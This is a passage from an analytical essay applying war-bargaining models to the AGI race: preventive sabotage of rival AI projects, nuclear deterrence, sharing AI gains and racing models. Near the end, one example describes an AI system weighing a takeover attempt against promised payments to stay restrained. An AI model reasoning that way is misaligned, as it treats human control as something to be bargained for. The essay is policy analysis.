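So far we have assumed that neither side can change A's rise, but A could choose to grow less. In the main example, A expects 4 from a war. If it limited its growth so that B's chance of winning fell only to 0.433, A could give B the whole prize this year, keep two-thirds of it every year afterwards, and end up with 6.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) built a two-period model in which the parties can trade the sources of military power as well as territory. He proved that they never fight in it, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise be. The rising state can give up weapons or positions now, which reduces what it can demand later, so the other state does not need to trust it. Governments have made such bargains. The Cuban missile crisis ended with a deal over the missiles, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to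 limit intermediate-range nuclear forces. India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. France also withdrew its troops ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, but Germany declared war on it four days later.

Chadefaux's result implies that if power shifts still cause wars, something must make bargaining over power impossible or not worthwhile. He pointed to third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of separating military resources from other kinds. His basic model assumes that military resources have no other use. That assumption fits missiles better than AI, because the data centres and models that could change a military balance are also used in business and research, and a state that limited them would lose those benefits too.

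Some concessions are themselves sources of power, like the islands that Finland refused to cede in 1939. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that the fear of one such concession leading to another is not enough to cause war. As long as small concessions change the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger state can always find a demand just small enough that the other prefers to yield. The result is a series of small gains, often called salami tactics. If territory has a large effect on the odds, the side that starts out larger eventually takes all or nearly all of the other's territory, but if the effect is small, the two usually settle into a stable balance.

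War becomes possible when a small concession makes the chance of winning a war jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. The size of the jump required is disputed. In Fearon's model, any jump can lead to war if the states are patient enough, partly because the model treats the losses from war as one-off, so they become trivial beside a long future. Powell instead assumed that war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a tenth and the state being asked for concessions holds the bargaining power, the probability of winning must jump by at least 0.11. Chadefaux added that even without a jump, peace depends on both sides valuing the future equally.

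Concessions involving AI may be safer when a state can make them in stages. A state could hand over computer chips in small batches and stop if the other side broke its word, but this approach would fail for a decisive training method if the rival could work out the rest from the first part.

### Arming in secret

Two states cannot bargain over a programme that only one of them knows about. In an article that Monteiro summarised in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, he and Alexandre Debs argue that economic growth rarely shifts power quickly enough to cause a preventive war, and that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals could see such an investment perfectly, they would attack before it shifted the balance of power. The state would foresee the attack and not invest, so there would be peace. In their account, such an investment leads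 to war only when rivals are uncertain whether it is under way.

Even a weak suspicion that a rival is arming can lead to war. In the main example, A may have a secret programme that would cut B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1 next year. Without a programme, B's chance stays at 0.5. Even if A gives B the entire prize this year, which is the most it can do, B expects more from war if it thinks the probability of a programme is above one in six. B may therefore attack when A was not arming.

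A government wrongly suspected of secretly preparing a shift in power has a strong reason to open its facilities to inspection, but inspection has to cover whatever would shift the balance. Satellites reveal data centres but not the algorithms running in them, so the theory gives more reason to worry about hidden advances in AI than about a visible build-up of chips. Whether a government would attack a rival's AI project on such a suspicion also depends on what an attack could achieve and on the likely retaliation.

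### Trade barriers and export controls

Rivals may also avoid a war by keeping the prize small. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) models a rising state that controls a barrier to trade, such as restrictions on its own market. The "war" in the model is mainly a trade war of embargoes or prohibitive tariffs, though it can also be a military one. War would make the barrier permanent, but if peace holds, the rising state removes it once the shift in power is over. By going to war, the declining state would therefore give up its share of a richer market later to fight for a share of a poor one.

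Suppose B's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and war costs each side a lump sum of 1, the equivalent of 0.1 a year. With free trade, B expects 4 from war and at most 2.8 from peace, so it attacks. If a barrier removes 30% of the market's value, B expects only 2.5 from war, which is the most A can offer it in peace. A lower barrier would not prevent war. A loses some trade this year but expects 7.2 in total, compared with 4 from a war under free trade.

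Liu and Wen applied the model to the United States and China. They argue that trade barriers helped keep relations calm until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing the barriers then enlarged both the market and the shift in power. The United States began a trade war in 2018. This sequence fits the model, but Liu and Wen also credit the earlier calm to the Cold War, a slower shift in power and American hopes that China would become democratic. We therefore can't tell from this case how much the barriers contributed. The model also depends on the assumption that war destroys most of the future gains from trade.

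In their model, the barrier makes victory less valuable but does not slow the stronger side's rise. They contrast it with a 2021 model by Schram, in which the declining state uses low-level conflict to slow its rival's growth. American controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China look more like Schram's case, though neither model concerns them. In the main example, if the United States expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in a year, controls that held that chance at 0.45 would remove its reason to attack.

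This application assumes the United States is the declining side. If Chinese leaders expect American AI to pull further ahead, the same controls hasten China's decline and give China a stronger reason to act early.

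## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI would soon leave China unable to resist American demands, China would be in the position of B, the declining side in the power-shift model. It would be stronger now than it expected to be later, and it could not rely on any American promise to hold back. The United States could also become the declining side if it had AGI and saw that China was about to catch up and end its monopoly.

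In the model, B's only form of attack is a war that settles everything, but a state worried about a rival's AI project has more limited options. Karl Mueller of RAND lists many of them in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A state could attack laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the AI models themselves or the people who build them. It could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs, assassins or threats. Some of these attacks would start a war, but others might never become public.

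### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known argument that states will attack to stop rivals' AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "mutually assured AI malfunction", after Cold War mutually assured destruction. Under this idea, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already the default situation, and that governments should make it more stable because it would force the great powers to develop AI more slowly and keep pace with each other.

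The argument rests on a commitment problem. An essay defending the idea in AI Frontiers points out that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If only one state had superintelligence, it could probably dominate its rivals completely, so they would have no way to make it keep such a promise.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is ahead and China is deciding whether to attack.

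His first claim is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. He gives this claim a probability of about 70%. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI did most AI research, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to defeat China's nuclear deterrent.

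Delaney next estimates a chance of about 60% that China will then attack severely enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Cyberattacks are the mildest option he considers. China might also secretly hire criminals to cut cables. It might kill leading researchers, fire conventional missiles at data centres, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics. He thinks the harsher actions are much less likely. China might hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to copy American advances quickly enough to prevent a large gap.

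Delaney also puts the chance that the United States would then back down, rather than risk a world war, at about 60%. Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. The estimates also imply a 42% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months or more, and a 17% chance that this happens and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 25% figure is sensitive to them. If each claim had a 50% chance, the product would be 12.5%.

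### Objections to the sabotage plan

The threat of sabotage can deter the leading state only if that state knows what would provoke it. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but there is no clear moment at which an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs so gradually that no single step seemed worth attacking. He also offers the reply that an unclear threshold can still deter. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if it knew that nobody would respond.

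The leading state could threaten to retaliate, but that might not work either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly accept an exchange in which each side wrecked the other's AI industry, since it had less to lose. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than a similar attack, and its rival might doubt that it would carry out such a threat over a limited attack. An attacker that expected to stay anonymous would have even less reason to fear retaliation. Defences that only make an attack less likely to succeed may not deter it, because some of these attacks cost so little that they are worth trying even if they are very unlikely to succeed.

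Critics also disagree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Mutual sabotage can restrain both sides only if both remain vulnerable. Delaney observes that anyone who favours mutual sabotage should therefore want remote data centres, which a rival could destroy with fewer deaths, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, however the race goes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

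It would be hard to keep the American AI industry vulnerable on purpose. Mueller notes that the industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private companies. These features also make it hard for China to stop the industry with a few small attacks.

### Why a monopoly may be the more dangerous moment

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a less alarming conclusion than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they developed a framework for judging when a state might go to war over AGI and applied it to three scenarios. They found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

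Their framework has four variables, quoted in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well possible preventive actions would work, how much the state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger. The power-shift model covers most of this, but it leaves out actions short of war, which may fail or only delay the rival.

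According to the RAND report that Clark quotes, the pressure to attack is greater if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. It is greater still if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state to develop AGI to keep its lead. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has more time to catch up and less reason to attack.

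The power-shift model suggests one reason why a monopoly on AGI could be more dangerous than the race to achieve it. Compare two states that each expect their chance of winning a war to fall by 0.4. The challenger's chance is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 because its rival is close to AGI, and the monopolist's from 0.9 to 0.5 because its rival is catching up. With the same discount factor as before, 0.9, the challenger will attack only if war costs it less than 0.4 of the prize each year. The monopolist will attack at any cost below 0.8, because it has a much better chance of winning if it fights now.

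A monopolist would also have better weapons for the attack, and it would not have to guess whether AGI was possible. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider a similar case, in which the first country to get AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals could get it too, if nuclear weapons did not deter it.

In its main finding, RAND's working paper compared the chances of preventive *war*. The later version, retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive *attacks* and still rates the probability of war as low. A preventive attack, such as a cyberattack on a data centre, need not start a war. This helps to reconcile RAND's judgement with Delaney's much higher figure, which covers any attack that delays American AI by six months, including hacking.

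### Would nuclear retaliation survive AGI?

Most of the arguments for preventive attack assume that the first state to develop AGI could dominate the others. Fearon rejected this assumption in an essay published alongside Mueller's, arguing that AGI is unlikely to make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. He used "AGI" broadly, for everything from current systems to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AI staying close to human level.

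Fearon argued that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it is quite safe from invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give up its weapons, despite having a far larger arsenal. Fearon concluded that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

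He compared conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as how strong it is. In terms of the bargaining model, AGI might greatly improve a state's chance of winning a conventional war without improving the deal it could get on anything its rival considered vital.

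To escape this situation, a state would need to either destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thought both were unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. AGI might help find them, but the attack would still depend on thousands of pieces of equipment working as planned. If it involved 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be about 37%. The defender could lower the odds further by using decoys or moving its forces at random. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put some of theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

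A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon expected states that feared such an attack to disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. They could also protect their launch orders with printed tables of random codes.

The attacker also could not test its plan. An AI system can improve at chess or at running air traffic because it can learn from many games or flights, but nobody can rehearse a real attack on another country's entire nuclear arsenal. A simulation would rest on many assumptions, and leaders would have to risk their own cities on its estimated odds of success without knowing whether a more sophisticated forecast was more accurate or just more misleading.

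Fearon considered a perfect missile defence even harder to build. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably, and they can add cheap decoys until the defender cannot track them all. They also do not need missiles. If traffickers can bring huge quantities of drugs into a country, a government might be able to smuggle in small nuclear devices or release underwater drones near a port. He cited Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields as a recent example of smuggling weapons deep into enemy territory.

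### What the argument leaves open

Fearon acknowledged that AGI could help states seize territory that their nuclear-armed rivals did not consider vital, and that a sudden lead in cyber weapons could be very useful in a conventional war, at least for a short time. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that, if nuclear deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race to AGI could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its ability to use force elsewhere. For example, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

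Fearon also accepted that states might respond dangerously to threats to their arsenals. For example, Goldstein and Salib write that a government that feared AI-guided assassinations might let more officers order a nuclear launch, and that other governments might build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. These steps would preserve deterrence but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

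Rendall and colleagues question how much anyone can say about a superintelligence's limits. They compare people trying to work out whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. Fearon had objected that analysts cannot discuss policy sensibly if they may imagine any ability that physics allows. He has a point, because the same assumption would justify attacking every AI project in the world, but this does not show that such abilities are unlikely. His argument is strongest for AI that must still work through ordinary sensors, missiles and factories. He acknowledged that it is weakest for AI that could control the people who command the weapons, and said he did not know what could be done about an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders.

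### How much risk is an attack worth?

A simple extension of the model shows how much depends on whether Fearon is right. Suppose B holds half of a prize worth 1 a year. A's AI project is expected to reduce B's share from next year, and A offers no compensation. Attacking the project would certainly stop it but might lead to nuclear war, which B considers as bad as losing 10, the value of the whole prize over all years. The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war at which attacking is still worthwhile for B.

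| Effect of the attack | If B expects its share to fall to zero | If B expects its share to fall to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the project by one year | 4% | 0.6% |
| Delays the project by three years | 10% | 1.7% |
| Stops the project for good | 30% | 6% |

If B's nuclear weapons protect its most important interests, as Fearon expects, the right-hand column of the table is closer to the truth. B should then accept no more than a fifth of the risk it would accept if it expected to lose everything. The acceptable risk also depends on how long an attack would delay the project. Bombing data centres would leave the algorithms intact, and the owner could rebuild, perhaps underground. If B expects to gain only a year, even a leader who fears total defeat should not accept a risk of nuclear war above 4%.

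The figures depend on how bad B thinks a nuclear war would be, and the model leaves out the damage from smaller forms of retaliation. But a covert cyberattack might carry a risk of nuclear war well below 1%, in which case it could be worthwhile even in the right-hand column. Missile strikes on another nuclear power are much harder to justify.

### When false beliefs are enough

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do or how soon it arrives. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain control of everything will act as if the left-hand column of the table were correct. In 1941 Japan's leaders started a disastrous war with the United States out of strategic desperation, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel similarly desperate. He therefore advises the leading state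 not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. But he admits that AI companies influence these beliefs more than the US government does, and that they have strong reasons to make bold claims to attract investment.

This argument does not show that an attack is likely. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may have no interest in one. They might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then steal what they could and try to make better use of the technology. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unknown size.

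Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that fear of AI would lead to preventive war. A state might be unable to eliminate its rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. But they think that, to keep its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a state might accept some danger of nuclear war, much as President Kennedy did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Clear evidence of this would remove the doubts that now make leaders cautious, and the pace of improvement would leave little time to negotiate.

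False beliefs are also dangerous in a crisis that starts for some other reason. Fearon thought a planned nuclear first strike was unlikely even if AGI improved its chances of success somewhat. He worried more about two states that each feared the other was about to strike. Rendall and colleagues agree that such fears, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government that felt sure its submarines would survive could wait. It could gain that confidence by protecting its own forces well, without having to persuade its rival of anything.

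### Taiwan

A war involving AI could begin over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Taiwan matters to the bargaining problem partly because a state that gained control of its chip factories, or cut off its rival's supply, could change how much computing power each side would have later.

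Fearon's argument also applies less well to Taiwan. Nuclear weapons protect the American mainland from invasion, but China may care more about Taiwan than the United States does, and may accept a higher nuclear risk over it. Fearon noted that AGI could help China find and destroy American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war. He added that missiles already seriously threaten those forces, and that the United States could protect them better by dispersing and moving them.

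Once a war had begun, attacks on AI projects would seem less extreme. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on data centres in the United States would be easier to imagine if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Mueller notes that either side might also attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its enemy or put pressure on the enemy's government. Those attacks could do the same damage as preventive ones.

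### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedent is the use of force against nuclear programmes, where states also tried to stop a rival from acquiring a technology that would make it more powerful. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

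Governments have also considered such attacks and decided against them. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered attacking China's small arsenal in 1969, after the two countries fought on their border. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and no rival government tried to bomb any of their programmes before they succeeded.

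In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the country developing the weapons was highly autocratic. The United States and China have very different interests but have not fought each other since the Korean War. An American government might see China as a highly autocratic rival, but the finding about autocracy gives no reason to expect China to attack the United States.

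This record is an imperfect guide to AI. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States have them. Reactors and enrichment plants are also rare and fairly distinctive targets, while companies use the same data centres for ordinary business and advanced AI research. A nuclear test shows that a country has succeeded, but no comparable event would show that an AI project had become dangerous.

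Attacks on nuclear programmes have not always stopped them. Iraq began a larger, secret programme after Israel destroyed its reactor, and Iran continued to enrich uranium after Stuxnet. If attacks on AI projects had similar results, the attacker would gain some time but face a rival that was more secretive and better protected.

Stuxnet is probably a better guide than the air strikes to how two nuclear powers would act. It did physical damage without an open attack, and nobody claimed responsibility, which made it easier for Iran to avoid a war. The United States or China might therefore try to sabotage the other's AI project long before it would consider bombing it. But the victim might misjudge who was responsible, or treat the sabotage as the start of a larger attack.

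## Can the stakes of the AI transition be divided?

A leader has the most reason to bomb or sabotage a rival's AI project if only one side can benefit from advanced AI. If both sides could share the benefits, losing the race would be less harmful, and they would have something to negotiate over.

Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would cost each side 0.1, so both prefer peace to war if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. If the prize comes in three equal pieces, A can take two and B one, which gives A about 0.67. If automation halves the costs of war, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.65, and no division into thirds falls within it. If the prize cannot be split at all, the side left without it would rather fight unless war is very costly. B, for example, would give up the whole prize if war cost it more than 0.4, the share it could expect to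 win by fighting.

### Payments and lotteries

Rivals can often divide a prize indirectly, with one taking all of it and paying the other. If A took the prize, B would accept any payment above 0.3, and A would pay up to 0.5. Fearon pointed out that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Concessions on another issue can also serve as payment.

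Rivals can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Fearon imagined the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternating every few years, but he thought this would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. Some later scholars cited by Powell argue that territory can come to seem indivisible because of how leaders justify their claims to it. A government that tells its citizens the AI race can have only one winner may likewise find it harder to accept a share.

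Powell counts indivisible stakes as a commitment problem because the two sides could hold a lottery instead of fighting. Suppose A and B draw lots for the prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war. A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting, so each gains 0.1 by avoiding the damage of war. A lottery helps even when A is so risk-seeking that no fixed share would satisfy both sides, because it offers the same gamble without the damage.

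The loser of the lottery would start a war, because losing leaves it with nothing, while war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both can foresee this, so the lottery does not settle the dispute. Powell compared it to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

The loser would accept the result if its chance of winning a war afterwards were below 0.1, because it would then expect to lose more from fighting than it would gain. A prize that brought overwhelming power might reduce the loser's chance that far, but only once the winner had it. If A and B drew lots for the right to build a superintelligence, the loser could still attack before the winner finished building it.

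Powell's argument matters for policy because negotiators can do little about a prize that nobody can share in any way, but if the obstacle is trust, they can look for ways to make an agreement hold.

### What can the parties share?

Much of what governments and companies want from AI is easy to divide. They can split computer chips and revenue in almost any proportion, as well as the land, energy and raw materials that a much larger economy would use. The owner of a model can let others use it without handing over a copy, but a rival may put little value on access that the owner can cut off.

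The more AI is expected to add to present wealth, the more any settlement depends on promises of later payment. Suppose the prize is worth ten times everything A owns today, and B will not settle for less than 30% of it. A can pay at most 10% in advance. The rest has to come out of A's future gains, and by then A may be too strong for B to collect.

Being first to superintelligence is indivisible in that only one side can do it, unless both arrive together. But being first would matter much less if the second side soon caught up. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to be not far behind even if the United States keeps its lead, because AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their work. He thinks the main limit on these states will be their computing power. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers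 a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing leads. Only a self-reinforcing lead would make being first close to an all-or-nothing prize.

Beliefs about this already affect the policies people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage called for a more aggressive response.

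Two states cannot each have sole control of a single system that dominates the world, but they could agree on what it should do. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of complete victory, which it values at 100, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects, while keeping some of every species. If each side values this outcome at 60, both do better than by racing.

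This example works because the two movements care most about different things. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. Two people who both value worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. They can still divide the resources, but neither gains much from how the other uses their share.

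Offering money can also backfire when people hold a value sacred. Tomasik cites research suggesting that it makes them less willing to compromise, though they may give up one sacred value for another. He notes that even modern issues, such as Iran's nuclear programme, can become sacred. If a government came to see leadership in AI as sacred, its rivals might do better to offer it recognition or a role in governing the technology than a share of the profits.

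Two rival countries can both survive, and either can lose some wealth or influence without disappearing, so national survival need not be an indivisible stake even though a country cannot half exist. The rivals' aims conflict if one can be sure of surviving only by becoming strong enough to dominate the other. Nuclear weapons now let several states feel fairly safe at once. If AI took that safety away, the stronger state's promise to leave the weaker one alone would be hard to believe, and survival would again be a commitment problem.

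### Who would gamble?

Even if the parties can divide a prize, they may disagree about how large a guaranteed share must be to be worth as much as a chance of getting everything. The table assumes that each side has an even chance of winning and that fighting costs nothing.

| How satisfaction grows with an actor's share | Smallest certain share it would accept instead of an even chance of everything | Shares that two such rivals could agree on |
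|---|---|---|
| With the square of the share | 0.71 | None |
| In proportion to the share | 0.50 | Only an even split |
| With the square root of the share | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| With the tenth root of the share | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.999 |

An actor whose satisfaction grows in proportion to its resources will rationally turn down a certain 40% for an even chance of everything, because the gamble brings it more on average. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, it will take the 40%. Some actors would reject even a fair split. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and who would therefore prefer an even chance of all the matter in the universe to a guarantee of half. He thinks such actors are rare.

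Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) shows that an actor with sharply diminishing returns to resources can be satisfied with little, even when the stakes are enormous. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. But suppose its satisfaction from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. Then it would prefer a promise of about $394 to attempting a takeover, even if it saw only a 51% chance that people would keep the promise. Small promises are also easier to believe, because they cost little to keep.

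Governments probably get diminishing returns from much of what they want. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, a country with a tenth of the new total would be as rich as the whole world is today, enough to meet most of its people's material needs. A government that cared mainly about its citizens' welfare would have little reason to risk that share for a chance at the other nine-tenths, though one that wanted above all to spread an ideology or to be stronger than its rival might.

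Great wealth could also change what actors want. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that people who have met their ordinary needs may turn to goods they always want more of, so more of them would value resources in proportion to their amount. This is a reason to bargain early, while modest shares still satisfy most parties. Tomasik likewise thought the resources of space would be easiest to divide before anyone started to spread into it. But an early agreement would have to hold despite later changes in power and values.

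### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a race in which two states may deploy AGI even though each expects to lose by doing so. Suppose AGI is worth V if it works safely, which happens with probability π. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The first state to deploy also pays an investment cost I. If AGI is safe, the other state, the follower, gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

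Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it has no effect on whether a state would rather lead or follow. A state prefers to lead whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

But deploying is worth its risks only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the values of V between these two thresholds the suicide region. Suppose I = 1, D = 20, and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything and V = 4, the leader expects −1.8 and the follower −4, so both rush to lead. Doubling D makes both payoffs worse by 4 and leaves the advantage of leading at 2.2. Doubling D also widens the suicide region, because AGI now has to be worth more to justify its risks.

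Tan assumes that the follower's share is close to zero because he expects the first state with AGI to dominate its rival completely. The table shows what happens if the follower gets a larger share.

| Follower's share | V above which a state would rather lead than follow | V above which deploying is worth its risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.20 | 2.08 | 7.81 |
| 0.40 | 6.25 | 10.42 |
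| 0.44 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.50 | None | 12.50 |

The suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D), or about 0.44 in this example. Smaller shares make states wait until AGI is worth more, but they do not eliminate the region. A share of 0.20 widens it slightly, because a leader who must share also gains less from deploying. The share needed to eliminate the region approaches one half as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

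The result also depends on the assumption that the rival will race. If neither state deployed, both would get zero, which is better than the −1.8 the leader expects, so a state would wait if it were sure its rival would too. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose whether to speed up, and give the second to reach AGI a positive payoff. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that his model describes a race that has already begun.

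If each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, fear of catastrophe makes the race worse. Suppose the winner takes everything and each state gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's only 70%. Being first then seems to cut the expected loss from catastrophe by 2, which is more than the investment cost of 1. Each state would therefore rather deploy first even if AGI had no economic value.

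Other models suggest that a large prize can make actors race even when doing so is against their interests. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three AI companies moving from automated software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts, a transition the AI Futures Project expects to take about a year and a half. A shared limit on research would stretch the transition to 69 months. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates more than 90% of the extra risk from racing if racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69% if the chance is 25%.

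These percentages fall to 65% and 44% if Gan averages over the two orders in which he can remove the contest and the companies' disregard for the risk they impose on one another. He also chose the strength of the contest to match a race speed he had set in advance, so the model is not independent evidence that the prize matters this much. In his model, the companies would slow down if they all published their findings at once, because none could get ahead. In practice, as he notes, companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

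Tan's remedy for the winner-takes-all prize is a windfall clause, an advance agreement to share the gains from AGI. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that this needs an enforcer with power over the parties, and no world government exists. It instead proposes a voluntary scheme funded from the gains of the race. In the example above, the winner would have to hand over 44% of the prize just when, on Tan's assumption, it had become strong enough to refuse.

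## Can the leading state credibly promise restraint?

A promise to leave weaker countries alone has the same weakness as a windfall clause, because the winner of the AI race may be strong enough to break it. If the leading state could make a credible commitment to restraint, meaning a promise that others have good reason to believe, its rivals would have less reason to attack its AI projects, even if they expected it to win the race.

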